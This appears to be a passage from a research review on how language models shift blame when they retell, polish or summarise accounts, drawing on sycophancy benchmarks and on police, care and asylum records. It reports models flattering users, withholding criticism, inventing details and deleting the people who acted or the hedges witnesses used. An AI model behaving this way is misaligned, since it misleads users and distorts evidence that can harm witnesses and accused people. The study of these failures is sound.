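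### The arrest in Cagliari

One of the articles reported an arrest in Cagliari, Italy, in December 2020. It said a man "persuaded his ex-partner to come to his home and then allegedly raped her". Retelling this as a neutral observer, GPT wrote that the man invited the woman over to discuss their past relationship, and that "as the conversation progressed, it escalated into an alleged sexual assault."

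In the article, the man is the subject of "raped" and the woman is its object. In the story, the subject is "it", meaning the conversation, and neither person appears in the sentence. A conversation involves two people, so the new wording hints that she had some part in what followed. "Escalated" makes the assault sound like something that developed gradually instead of something he decided to do.

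Legal caution doesn't explain the change, because the article's "allegedly" already allowed for the possibility that he was innocent. One detail makes him look worse. In the story, he invited her "under the pretext" of talking, which sounds more calculating than "persuaded". But both judges still found a Vanishing Actor here and ruled it unwarranted. Fact checks and counts of passive verbs tend to miss a sentence like this because it is active and contradicts nothing in the article.

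People were writing like this long before language models. *Telling it like it isn't* (Coates and Wade, 2004) describes earlier research in which Canadian judges wrote about sexual assaults as though both people had taken part. One judge wrote that "they [had] French kissed" when a man had forced his tongue into a victim's mouth. Coates and Wade then examined 64 judgments against convicted men and found 208 psychological explanations for the assaults, such as drink, stress or sexual urges. They classed almost all of these as hiding the violence or reducing the man's responsibility. This classification depends on their view of what such explanations do, since a judge who writes "he was drunk at the time" may only be reporting a relevant fact.

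A model could have learned the habit from texts of this kind. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) gives the example of a news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting", where a clearer version would say that police officers shot and killed him. The paper suggests that systems trained on news reports might reproduce the way the press plays down police violence. If so, a model asked to sound neutral might use this wording because it is common in official and journalistic prose. Park and colleagues didn't test where the habit came from.

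### How the narrators differed

For each accountability distortion, the judges recorded whether it reduced or increased someone's responsibility. The table covers the distortions that concerned the perpetrator, and its percentages exclude findings with no clear direction.

| Narrator | Lightened | Increased | Share lightened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral observer | 35 | 2 | 95% |
| Rescuer | 67 | 14 | 83% |
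| Historian | 34 | 8 | 81% |
| Survivor | 33 | 10 | 77% |
| Descendant | 35 | 12 | 74% |
| Witness | 23 | 8 | 74% |
| Neighbour | 30 | 12 | 71% |
| Perpetrator | 165 | 72 | 70% |
| Journalist | 21 | 14 | 60% |
| Victim | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Investigator | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Bereaved relative | 30 | 44 | 41% |
| **All** | **548** | **265** | **67.4%** |

Onlookers and helpers (the neutral observer, rescuer, historian, witness and neighbour) were the most lenient group. Together they lightened the perpetrator's responsibility in 81% of clear cases, more often than the perpetrators themselves did. The victim's side did so in 57%, but survivors and descendants were much more lenient than victims. Only the bereaved clearly increased the perpetrator's responsibility more often than they lightened it. For victims, journalists and investigators, the difference could easily be due to chance.

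The overall tilt comes partly from how Park and colleagues defined the types. Vanishing Actor and Causal Fading both take blame away, so most such changes will help whoever was responsible. An edit that makes someone look guiltier would often count as an Invented Addition, and the 67.4% doesn't include those. If a retelling of the warehouse accident had Dave looking at his phone as he reversed, a figure like this probably wouldn't include that change. The result is therefore good evidence that retelling removes blame from stories, but it can't establish that retelling removes more blame than it adds.

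The neutral observer's 35 to 2 record is still hard to explain as loyalty. This narrator has no stake, and nobody asked it to go easy on the perpetrator, so the record looks like constant drift.

There are also signs that the drift depends on who is telling the story, and they are clearer in the counts than in the percentages. Each narrator told roughly 160 stories. In the perpetrator's stories, findings of lightened responsibility outnumbered findings of increased responsibility by 93, compared with 33 in the neutral observer's. In the stories told by the bereaved, increases outnumbered reductions by 14. This is what one would expect if the models favoured the perpetrator by default and the narrator's voice either strengthened or counteracted that tendency.

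Some of this may be because a perpetrator who tells the story appears in nearly every sentence, which gives the model more chances to distort what he did, in either direction. A change that both judges noticed also seems to be counted twice, so there are fewer separate changes than the table shows.

Park and colleagues gave each article only one narrator, so they can't separate the narrator's effect from the article's. They shuffled the articles first, so the bereaved relatives are unlikely to have received a systematically different kind of crime. But the neutral observer's figures are based on only 37 clear findings, and a few unusual articles could shift them noticeably. A stronger test would have the perpetrator and the bereaved relative tell the same story.

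Some difference between narrators is expected because the prompt tells the model whose account to give. *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict* (1990) had people write about a time when someone angered them and a time when they angered someone else. As victims, they tended to describe the other person's behaviour as arbitrary or incomprehensible and the harm as lasting. As perpetrators, they presented their own behaviour as understandable and the incident as over. A model that softens the deed when speaking as a perpetrator is therefore imitating people fairly well, but a model editing a witness statement should not imitate anyone.

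### Asking for more blame

Users can also ask a model directly to shift blame. *Responsibility Perspective Transfer for Italian Femicide News* (Minnema, Lai and colleagues, 2023) tested whether early models could rewrite sentences about men killing women to put more responsibility on the killer. Four readers scored the results out of 10. The best GPT-3 version got 3.6 for how much it blamed the killer and 8 for keeping the original content. The shift in blame was modest, and this was a very small pilot with a model that is now very old.

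The failures are more relevant to testimony. When a sentence didn't mention who had done the killing, GPT-3 often made up the missing details. One original sentence quoted someone asking how people were supposed to feel "when there have been two deaths". GPT-3 added a man who had killed his ex-wife and then his new partner. In the actual case, a man had killed his former partner and then himself.

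If one edit removes the person who acted, it may therefore be difficult to restore them in the next. Suppose the worker's solicitor receives only the employer's version, in which "the shelf was struck", and asks another model to make clear who was responsible. The model would have to guess, and it might name the worker, the only person mentioned in that version.

### Is a polish closer to the summary or the story?

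A polished account, like a summary, has to stick to the source and gives the writer no reason to imagine a scene. But it is told in the first person, like a story, and is supposed to keep nearly everything in the original, which a summary can't do.

How much a model rewrites depends on the request. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* measured the share of original tokens that small open models replaced in short messages. When asked to fix only grammar, spelling and punctuation, the models replaced 2% to 6%. They replaced 10% to 36%, depending on the model, when asked "Please polish this message before I send it", and 29% to 63% when asked to make the message sound more professional. Llama-3.1-8B's professional versions were typically about 50% longer than the originals, which leaves room for invented details.

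The kind of rewriting matters as well as the amount. Translating the messages into German and back changed 21% of the tokens, yet an automatic reader could still recover 92% of the information about how toxic they were. After Qwen2.5-7B polished them, changing 25% of the tokens, the reader could recover only 76%. Translation software isn't designed to improve style, so the extra loss presumably came from the style the model favors when it polishes. The study measured hostility rather than blame, but a model that polishes prose by making it calm and impersonal might well remove both.

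The best evidence on how editing affects stated causes is that the personal stories in *Voice Under Revision* lost words like "because". This is a milder form of the change in the news stories, and it occurred without a new narrator or a demand for drama. So a grammar check is probably less likely to change how an account assigns blame than Park and colleagues' summaries were, while the risk from a general polish falls somewhere between that of the summary and that of the story. The risk from a request for a professional tone may be closer to that of the story, because workplace reports often contain sentences like "a collision occurred".

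The results by narrator are harder to apply to an edit, because a narrator is not the same as the party who commissions an edit. The perpetrator's stories are most like what Dave would get if he asked a chatbot to write up the accident from his side. The experiment didn't test anything like an employer having the worker's statement edited, where the worker is still the one speaking. It also used three small, cheap models, whose makers have since released newer ones. Larger models might keep Dave in the sentence more reliably, although larger models were not consistently better at preserving certainty in Belem and colleagues' tests.

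## Quarrels told by one side: sycophancy research

People often describe a quarrel to a chatbot and ask whether they were in the wrong. The model then has only one side's account, as it does when it edits the warehouse worker's statement. Researchers have studied these requests for advice far more than edits, mostly to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or please its user at the expense of independent judgement. A model that sides with its user when giving advice could plausibly also favour its user when editing.

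### How training can reward agreement

Models are trained on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. This training may teach them to write polished prose, but it could also teach them to agree with users. Suppose the worker asks whether the accident was their own fault. One answer says that Dave should have looked behind him. The other says the same but adds that stepping over the yellow line was risky. If people prefer the first answer even slightly more often, training will make answers like it more common. The marks don't record why someone preferred an answer, so training favors it whether they thought it was right or simply hoped to hear it.

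*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that some models matched their answers to the user's views, such as their politics, more than 90% of the time. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues later found models repeating users' factual mistakes and dropping correct answers to agree with them. Sycophancy is harder to test for in a quarrel, because nobody can look up who was right.

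Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, checked whether training data favour this behaviour by comparing preferred and rejected answers to 1,445 requests for advice from three public data sets. Of the preferred answers, 38% validated the person's feelings or views, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. The preferred answers also avoided clear guidance slightly more often (58% against 54%), but they were no more likely to accept the person's description of the problem. Training on data like these could therefore make a model gentler, but it doesn't explain why the model would accept the user's version of events, which matters more for testimony.

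### "Am I the asshole?"

On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and strangers judge whether the narrator was in the wrong. ELEPHANT uses these posts, along with other requests for advice, to test 11 models for what it calls social sycophancy, which means protecting the user's "face" too much. The term "face" comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used it for the image of themselves that people try to keep up in front of others.

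Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o check each answer for three signs of this. The table shows how often these signs appeared in answers to 3,027 general requests for advice.

| Measure | What counts | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's emotions or perspective | 72% | 22% |
| Indirectness | Hedging or making vague suggestions | 84% | 21% |
| Framing | Accepting the user's assumptions without question | 88% | 60% |

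On 2,000 Reddit posts whose narrators the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models' rates averaged 46 percentage points higher than those of the top human comments.

A fourth measure, moral sycophancy, needs no human comparison. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the narrator, and used GPT-4o to retell each one from the other person's side. The models then gave a one-word verdict on each version. A model counts as morally sycophantic if it clears both narrators.

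The 11 models, all now old, did this in 48% of cases on average. The four commercial models averaged 23% and the seven open ones 62%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%.

When a model clears both sides of a quarrel, it may not always be a failure of the model. In one example from Klem and Peters, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother left "to get drinks at a sports bar" without making dinner. In the flipped version, the mother asks about "a much-needed night with my coworkers". Someone who read only her version might reasonably side with her.

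*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of moral sycophancy by 13 points, but the rate remained substantial.

This flaw in the benchmark is also evidence about rewriting. When GPT-4o rewrote one party's first-person account as the other party's, it left out something important about half the time. But it was told to switch sides, not to polish the account, and a count of omissions doesn't show which party they helped.

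### Changing who tells the story

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, had models judge 131 disputes that had divided human readers. Scores ran from 1 (the post's author is firmly to blame) to 5 (the other people are), so a higher score favours the author. GPT-4o averaged 2.72 when it judged from outside, 3.30 when told to imagine being the author, and 1.82 when told to imagine being the author's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick moved from 3.83 to 2.28.

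Both models therefore favoured whichever party they played. But this was role-play, as with the narrators of the news stories, and an employer who wants a tidier statement doesn't ask the model to play a part.

Retelling one side's account in the third person can also change a model's verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, made small changes to 2,939 Reddit posts and had four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judge the results. Trivial edits, such as a different time of day, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as often as a model's verdict changed when it judged an unchanged post again. Retelling the post in the third person changed 27.3%. These verdicts shifted from blaming one party towards blaming everybody or nobody, rather than simply going against the narrator.

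Narrators who defended themselves could get harsher verdicts. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models said that nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. Across all the posts, sentences like this raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points. So a chatbot that adds a confident sentence to an employee's grievance could hurt the employee if the employer later asks a model to assess it.

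Asking for a verdict mattered even more. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent the models the post without instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Many answers offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

This makes another result harder to interpret. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models two versions of 200 of these posts. In the first, they asked the model to comment on "the narrator's actions". In the second, they gave it only the post, as if the user had written it. When a model criticised the narrator in the first version, it left that criticism out of its reply to the user in 27.7% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 46.3% (Llama 3.3) of cases. The reverse was rare.

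One narrator, while on jury duty, had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when asked to evaluate it, but when answering the narrator directly, it said only that jurors should be impartial and that disclosing the connection might have helped.

But only the first version asked for an evaluation. That could explain much of the difference, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that removing such a request makes models less critical.

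Li and colleagues' results on emotion don't have this problem, because they compare messages that all lacked the request. Telling the models that the user had been lonely raised the share of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 points. Distress raised it by 10.3, and even joy raised it by 7.8. People writing a grievance are often distressed, and may tell the chatbot so before asking for help.

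### Warmth mistaken for deference

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, object that the usual measures don't distinguish giving in to someone from being considerate towards them. Psychologists use the term "conversational receptiveness" for language that shows willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive person might acknowledge the other side, hedge a little and look for common ground, while still disagreeing. ELEPHANT's measures count several of these habits as sycophancy.

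To test this, Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite human comments that told Reddit users they were in the wrong. They asked it to make the comments more receptive without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewritten comments scored much higher for sycophancy on a combination of ELEPHANT's three measures and an older measure of positivity.

In an experiment, 200 participants also rated receptive rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale. The gain was slightly larger among participants who thought the person asking was in the wrong, so they weren't just rewarding replies that took the side they favoured. Much of ELEPHANT's gap between models and people may therefore come from comparing polite models with blunt Reddit commenters.

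Isley and colleagues then measured deference separately from tone. They gave each model a post in the user's own words and a neutral third-person version, and another model judged which answer put more blame on the user:

deference = (cases with more blame in the third person + half the cases with no difference) ÷ all cases

If a model assigns more blame in the third person in 12 cases out of 100, less in 8 and the same in 80, its score is (12 + 40) ÷ 100 = 0.52. A score of 0.5 means no overall tilt, and anything higher means the model goes easier on the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older open model Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

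This is good evidence against a general bias towards the user in those three models. But a score of 0.5 doesn't prove that their judgements are stable, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out, as shifts in certainty can.

The objection also mostly doesn't apply to ELEPHANT's fourth measure, because a one-word verdict can't be warm. The two findings are compatible if models accept whichever account they read, regardless of who is asking. Isley and colleagues changed "I" to "he" or "she" but kept the narrator's version of events, while ELEPHANT switched to the other person's version. A model that accepts either account would do well on the first test and badly on the second.

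This distinction matters for editing. In a request for advice, the user is also the storyteller. When an employer submits a worker's statement, the employer is the user and the worker is the storyteller, so believing the storyteller would help the worker, while pleasing the user would help the employer.

Tone and judgement can still affect each other. When Isley and colleagues simply told the models to be more receptive, Claude Sonnet 5's deference score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. Having each model write its answer first and then soften the wording largely avoided this increase. A request to make a statement "more sympathetic" might also change more than its tone, although the experiment did not involve editing statements.

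### What the model knows about the user

Personalisation gives a model information about its user, such as age, job or personality. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) added invented profiles to questions based on 250 Reddit posts and compared nine models' answers with and without them. The personalised answer was more validating in 63.8% of pairs and more hedged or deferential in 68.3%, where 50% would mean no difference. But the profiles made almost no difference to how the answers assigned responsibility (50.3%).

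For general advice, the profiles even made most models more likely to question the user's description of the problem. In ten-round debates between two copies of Qwen3 235B, a profile alone didn't make the model abandon its position significantly more often, but arguments full of the opponent's supposed personal experience did. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues had found that a profile alone increased agreement with doubtful claims, so a profile's effect seems to depend on the task.

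How people access a model also affects how sycophantic it is. Klem and Peters compared consumer apps with the programming interfaces that researchers normally use, testing ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On all four ELEPHANT measures combined, ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the interface. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps. Some of the difference may be warmth, but ChatGPT also cleared both sides of a quarrel of blame 24 percentage points more often in the app.

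DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, clearing both sides in 43% of cases in the app and 82.3% through the interface. The flawed flipped posts can't explain these gaps, because both set-ups used the same posts. An employee who pastes a grievance into an app may therefore get a different response than a laboratory test of the same model would suggest. Newer models have since replaced these four.

### Overcorrecting against the user

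Some models lean slightly against the person telling the story. In Liu and colleagues' evenly balanced disputes, three of the four models tended to blame that person; GPT-4o, for example, scored 2.72. Claude Sonnet 5's deference score of 0.47 suggests the same lean, though the margin of error reaches 0.50.

Efforts to reduce sycophancy can also go too far. When Cheng and colleagues told models to be less validating, they stopped validating people even when it was appropriate. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in longer conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing them. The models either gave way or, when told to put accuracy first, responded coldly and dismissively. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) presents a training method and reports excessive criticism alongside sycophancy to show the trade-off.

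A cold answer isn't necessarily biased against the user, but a stubborn model could do real damage when it edits an account. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) finds that methods for making models resist unsupported pressure often make them worse at accepting evidence. If the worker objects, "No, I wasn't sure about the line," that is the best available evidence of what the worker remembers, and an editor should accept it immediately.

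### From a verdict to an edit

When a model gives advice, it offers the user its own opinion, but a statement it edits is supposed to be the witness's evidence, addressed to someone else. A model can tell the worker that the accident wasn't their fault and still return "I might have stepped over the yellow line" unchanged. It can also give a stern verdict and then delete Dave from the statement as a routine edit. A user who wants a professional-sounding document may be happy with one that weakens their case.

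Sycophancy could affect an account even if the model never edits it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. A single exchange with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict. A worker who talks the accident over with a chatbot before writing an account might then leave out the yellow line without being asked to.

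FIGS comes closest to connecting advice with drafting. Its rules give the example of a team lead who wants to complain about a colleague's missed deadline and suspects, without evidence, that the delay was deliberate. A model breaks the rules if it demands the colleague's dismissal on those grounds, invents earlier mistreatment or calls the user "traumatized" when the user mentioned only frustration. Several of these failures would slant a complaint towards the person who asked for it. But the benchmark scores whole conversations and doesn't compare the finished complaint with the original account.

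To test whether biased verdicts and slanted edits are connected, researchers could ask the same models to judge an account and, in a separate chat, to edit it, once for each party. If the models that shift their verdicts most towards the user also slant their edits most, the two tendencies may share a cause. A stronger test would be to change one tendency and measure the other, for example by training a model to be less deferential in its verdicts and then checking whether its edits become fairer.

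Another way to test for sycophancy is to hide the user's position from the model. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that telling GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to ignore a user's opinion didn't reliably remove its influence. Showing them the answer of a fresh copy that hadn't been given the opinion worked much better. An editing experiment could likewise give one copy of a model the statement and the employer's name, and another copy only the statement. If both copies drop Dave from the statement, the model isn't doing it to please the employer.

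## Official records written from people's words: police, care and asylum

A person whose words go into a police report, a care record or an asylum file has much less control than someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel and can ignore the answer. This is because the institution chooses the software, checks the text and keeps the result.

These records can contain transcription errors, omissions and slant. A transcription error attributes the wrong words to someone, for example if software transcribes the warehouse worker's "I never crossed the line" as "I crossed the line". An omission leaves something out, such as the forklift's speed. Either becomes slant if it helps one side. An institution's records as a whole are slanted if such changes usually help the same side, which an error rate alone can't show.

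### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One is a product of Axon, a US company that makes police body cameras and Tasers. It drafts an officer's report from a recording. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The officer stops recording. The camera's audio uploads automatically, and software transcribes it.
2. The officer selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of roughly 200 to 800 words.
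3. The officer can speak or type extra details, which the system will "polish" and work into the draft.
4. A language model writes the report, by default in the first person, as the officer. Where it lacks information, it leaves a placeholder marked INSERT.
5. The officer corrects the draft, deals with the placeholders and types their name under a statement that the report matches their recollection.

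By default, the system doesn't draft reports about felonies or arrests, but a police department can change this. Axon's staff explain in *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that the model doesn't see the charge details from the second step, which is meant to stop it from drawing conclusions about the suspect.

The draft is based on sound, not video. Axon tells officers that the draft can't include anything nobody said aloud, and advises them to say what they see and decide while the camera is running. If an officer silently pushes a man, the push will be missing from the draft unless the officer adds it. If the officer shouts "Stop resisting!", those words will be in the transcript. The man can't add his own details to the draft. So the process could favour the officer even if the model summarised every transcript perfectly.

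The transcript may also contain errors. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that when people talk over each other, the software may attribute one person's words to another. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) used 27 published UK police recordings to test experimental systems that analyse both video and sound. The system that did best on most measures attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6% of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The recordings often showed dramatic incidents, and Draft One wasn't tested, so its error rate could be quite different.

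A report can misrepresent what someone said even when the transcript is correct. In *Axon's Draft One is Designed to Defy Transparency* (2025), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asks whether the model might treat "yeah" as a confession when the speaker only meant "I'm listening". If an officer asks the warehouse worker, "So you were over the yellow line?" and he replies, "Yeah, I mean, I might have been," a report that says "He confirmed that he was over the line" would turn a doubtful answer into an admission.

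### Whether anyone keeps the first draft

When EFF investigated in 2025, Draft One didn't save its original drafts. An Axon product manager said this was "by design", to avoid creating "disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. If a finished report contained a false claim, there was no record of whether the officer or the model had written it.

Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, but it is off by default. The system still doesn't store the details the officer dictates or types before the model starts writing. If the saved draft contains a claim that isn't on the recording, readers may be unable to tell whether the officer supplied it or the model invented it.

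California now requires police to keep the AI's first draft for as long as they keep the report. Under the law (AGORA, *California SB 524*), the report must also name the AI program and state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct, and the police must record who used the program and which footage it processed. The law doesn't expressly require them to keep the officer's extra details. Under the law, the AI draft also doesn't count as the officer's statement, which may make it harder for a defence lawyer to use the draft to show that the officer changed their story.

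Utah requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy, according to EFF's later comparison of the two states' laws. The US research organisation CNA (2026) also lists Texas and Colorado among the early states to regulate police use of AI, but says California's rules are the ones aimed specifically at report writing. Some prosecutors have gone further. In 2025, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, was refusing police narratives written with AI.

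### What researchers have measured

*No man's hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers, found that Draft One did not make report writing faster, although saving time is the main argument for using it. In Kulkarni and colleagues' paper, officers estimated that it saved them about 22 minutes per report, or 42% of the usual writing time. Officers may find editing a draft less tedious than writing one, and mistake that for speed.

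Axon's own study comes closest to measuring slant. In a blind comparison, 24 experts with a background in police equity and inclusion rated 113 pairs of reports written with and without the system. On a five-point scale, the assisted reports scored 4.13 for neutrality and 4.12 for objectivity, compared with 4.12 and 4.11 for the others. The assisted reports did better on terminology and coherence.

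The paper doesn't mention checking the reports against the recordings, so, as with the Singapore hospital's incident reports, a calm report could score well even if it left out the dispute. The scores also don't show who benefited if a report wasn't neutral.

Adams and other researchers later tested quality independently in *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026). They asked 92 experienced police supervisors to assess 80 reports from a randomised trial, 20 of which officers had written with Draft One. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy. Adams describes the difference as a drop from about the 50th percentile to the 36th in the American Civil Liberties Union's account of the study. Ratings of overall quality showed no clear difference, so the accuracy result is only moderate evidence that the reports were worse. The accuracy ratings also measured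 how accurate the reports seemed to supervisors, not how many errors they contained.

None of these studies measures whether AI-assisted reports favour the officer more than reports the officer would have written alone. Officers already write reports from their own point of view, so Draft One could reduce the slant, for instance by including a suspect's explanation that the officer would have left out.

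The software company may have an interest too. Stanley (2026), in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, points out that a company that sells other police technology could benefit if reports play down that technology's failures. Stanley presents no evidence that any company has slanted reports this way, but a test that compared only the officer's side with the suspect's could miss such a slant.

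### Victims' statements in Hertfordshire

Hertfordshire police in England tried a program called ADA, whose task was closer to editing a first-person account. Officers interviewed victims of domestic abuse by video, and ADA turned the audio into a draft witness statement in the victim's voice. The officer corrected the draft, and the victim signed it.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement, and Report Writing*, compared 14 AI drafts with eight statements written by officers. The AI drafts had fewer grammatical errors but were harder to read and less conversational. For the two interviews that had both an AI draft and an officer's statement, passive sentences made up 14.7% and 24.5% of the AI drafts, compared with 6.2% and 3.5% of the officers' versions.

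In one pair of statements, a man called John puts his hands around the witness's neck. In the officer's version, John had asked for more money and became aggressive when the witness refused. In ADA's version, the assault "was provoked by his anger towards me for locking my phone". The officer wrote that John released his hands, while ADA wrote that he stopped "of his own accord", which sounds almost like a point in his favour.

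Not all the differences help the same person, and some make John look worse. ADA describes an attempt to strangle the witness, a phrase the officer didn't use. When the witness called 999 on another occasion, John knocked the phone out of the witness's hand in the officer's version, but took it and disconnected the call in ADA's. The evaluation doesn't print the interview, so readers can't tell which version is right.

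One draft in the force's log of invented details said that the weather was clear and that nothing had blocked the witness's view of two people outside a house. The witness had said neither. A defence lawyer might attack an identification on these points, so the invention would help the prosecution. Perhaps the model had learned that police statements usually include such details. But ADA also left out exact dates that an officer had recorded, which would weaken a case. These are only a few selected errors, so they can't show whether ADA's drafts favour one side overall.

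Officers said they could look at the witness instead of typing, and an officer with dyslexia reported saving a lot of time. Overall, though, the force's figures implied about 18.5 extra minutes of work per incident. This was a small trial of the program's first version, and a revised version was ready for testing when the evaluation was published.

### Would a human reviewer notice?

Institutions usually respond to concerns about errors by pointing to human review. The City of Boulder, whose police use Draft One, accepts that drafts can contain mistakes and relies on officers to check and sign them. Axon offers departments two further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer must delete, such as a claim that a spy ring was "a group of highly trained squirrels". The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words.

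Suppose the warehouse worker tells an officer, "I might have stepped over the yellow line, I'm not sure. Dave reversed it into the shelf." Here is an invented draft:

> The worker stated that he stepped over the yellow line. The forklift then struck the shelf. [INSERT: describe injuries.] A group of highly trained squirrels fled the scene.

The officer deletes the mention of squirrels, describes a broken wrist and adds a paragraph about the warehouse. The report now passes every automatic check, but it still omits Dave and the worker's doubt. The placeholder shows the officer where the model detected a missing detail, but nothing shows that a hedge has been left out. Even moving words around counts towards the required changes.

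The officer didn't see the accident, so they can't rely much on memory to restore Dave and would have to compare the draft with the recording. Draft One makes this easier by displaying the transcript beside the draft, but if the transcript is wrong, the draft will contain the same mistake. By default, any new type of user account a department creates can open transcripts but not recordings.

A supervisor is even less likely to notice. In the 2026 quality study, supervisors were no better than chance at identifying AI-assisted reports. They rated those reports as less complete but approved them at the same rate as the others, about 22%. The researchers didn't deliberately remove hedges or actors from the reports, so this is only indirect evidence that a supervisor would overlook such omissions.

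Witnesses signed all the altered statements in Milne and Nunan's study, long before AI drafted any. Their review is therefore less reliable than one Hertfordshire officer suggested in arguing that a misleading statement should never get through, because both the officer and the witness read it. A person described in a police report usually doesn't even get the chance to read it and object.

### Care records with one fact changed

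In social care, a summary may influence how much help someone gets. In 2025, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested whether models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. He took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each with the gender swapped. He then had Llama 3, Gemma and two much older models, T5 and BART, summarise both versions.

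Llama 3 showed no measurable gender differences, while Gemma showed the largest. Gemma's summaries of the male versions included more about physical and mental health and described needs more directly. Its summaries of the female versions more often downplayed needs.

Because Rickman changed only the person's gender, a consistent difference between the two sets must come from how the model responds to gender. The models worked from written notes, so the recording and transcription errors that can occur in police work could not have affected the results. All four models are now obsolete, but the method would work on any model.

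The study measured bias against women, not bias in the council's favour. The two can coincide, because a council that underestimates a woman's needs may spend less on her care. But a model that understated everyone's needs equally would pass Rickman's test and still save the council money.

Social workers now also use AI to record and summarise their meetings. In interviews published by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2026, they said it saved time and let them pay more attention to the person in front of them. They also described errors, including a summary that wrongly indicated suicidal thoughts. That mistake could trigger an unnecessary intervention, but it doesn't obviously favour the council. Interviews can show that such errors happen, but not how often or whom they usually help.

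### Asylum interviews

The UK Home Office has tested a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide claims. Its 2025 evaluation found that the tool saved about 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and these were removed from the pilot.

The 9% combines summaries that contain errors with summaries that lack references, which are harder to check but may still be correct. It doesn't separate invented facts from omissions, or errors that would help an applicant from errors that would hurt one. The evaluation did not measure slant towards the Home Office.

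Small changes in certainty could matter a great deal in asylum cases, because officials often judge applicants' credibility partly by whether their accounts are consistent. Suppose an applicant says, "I think the soldiers came in March," and the summary records this as, "The soldiers came in March." If a document later puts the raid in April, the applicant appears to have contradicted it. The original answer would show that the applicant was unsure, but an official who uses the summary to save time may not read the full transcript.

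## Automatic measures and the slanted edits they miss

Officials usually read summaries because they don't have time to read every transcript, so they can't check each summary against its transcript themselves. Software could do the checking instead. Researchers have spent more than twenty years developing automatic ways to compare texts, and a company or court could use one to check an edited account before anyone relied on it.

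A measure can fail by flagging harmless rewording or by missing a change that matters. For testimony, a miss is usually worse, because the changed account reaches the court or the insurer with a good score, whereas a false alarm only takes someone a few minutes to check.

The employer's edit from the warehouse is a useful test. The worker wrote:

> I think the forklift was going too fast. Dave reversed it into the shelf and the boxes came down on me. I might have stepped over the yellow line, I'm not sure.

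The employer got back:

> I stepped over the yellow line. As the forklift was reversing, the shelf was struck and boxes fell.

### Shared words and shared topics

BLEU (2002) and ROUGE (2004), two early measures that are still in use, count the words and short phrases that two texts share. Thirteen of the 18 words in the employer's version also appear in the worker's. The longest phrase they share is "stepped over the yellow line", so the most damaging part of the edit raises its score the most. "Perhaps I crossed the line" would be much more faithful to the worker's last sentence, but it shares only three words with it.

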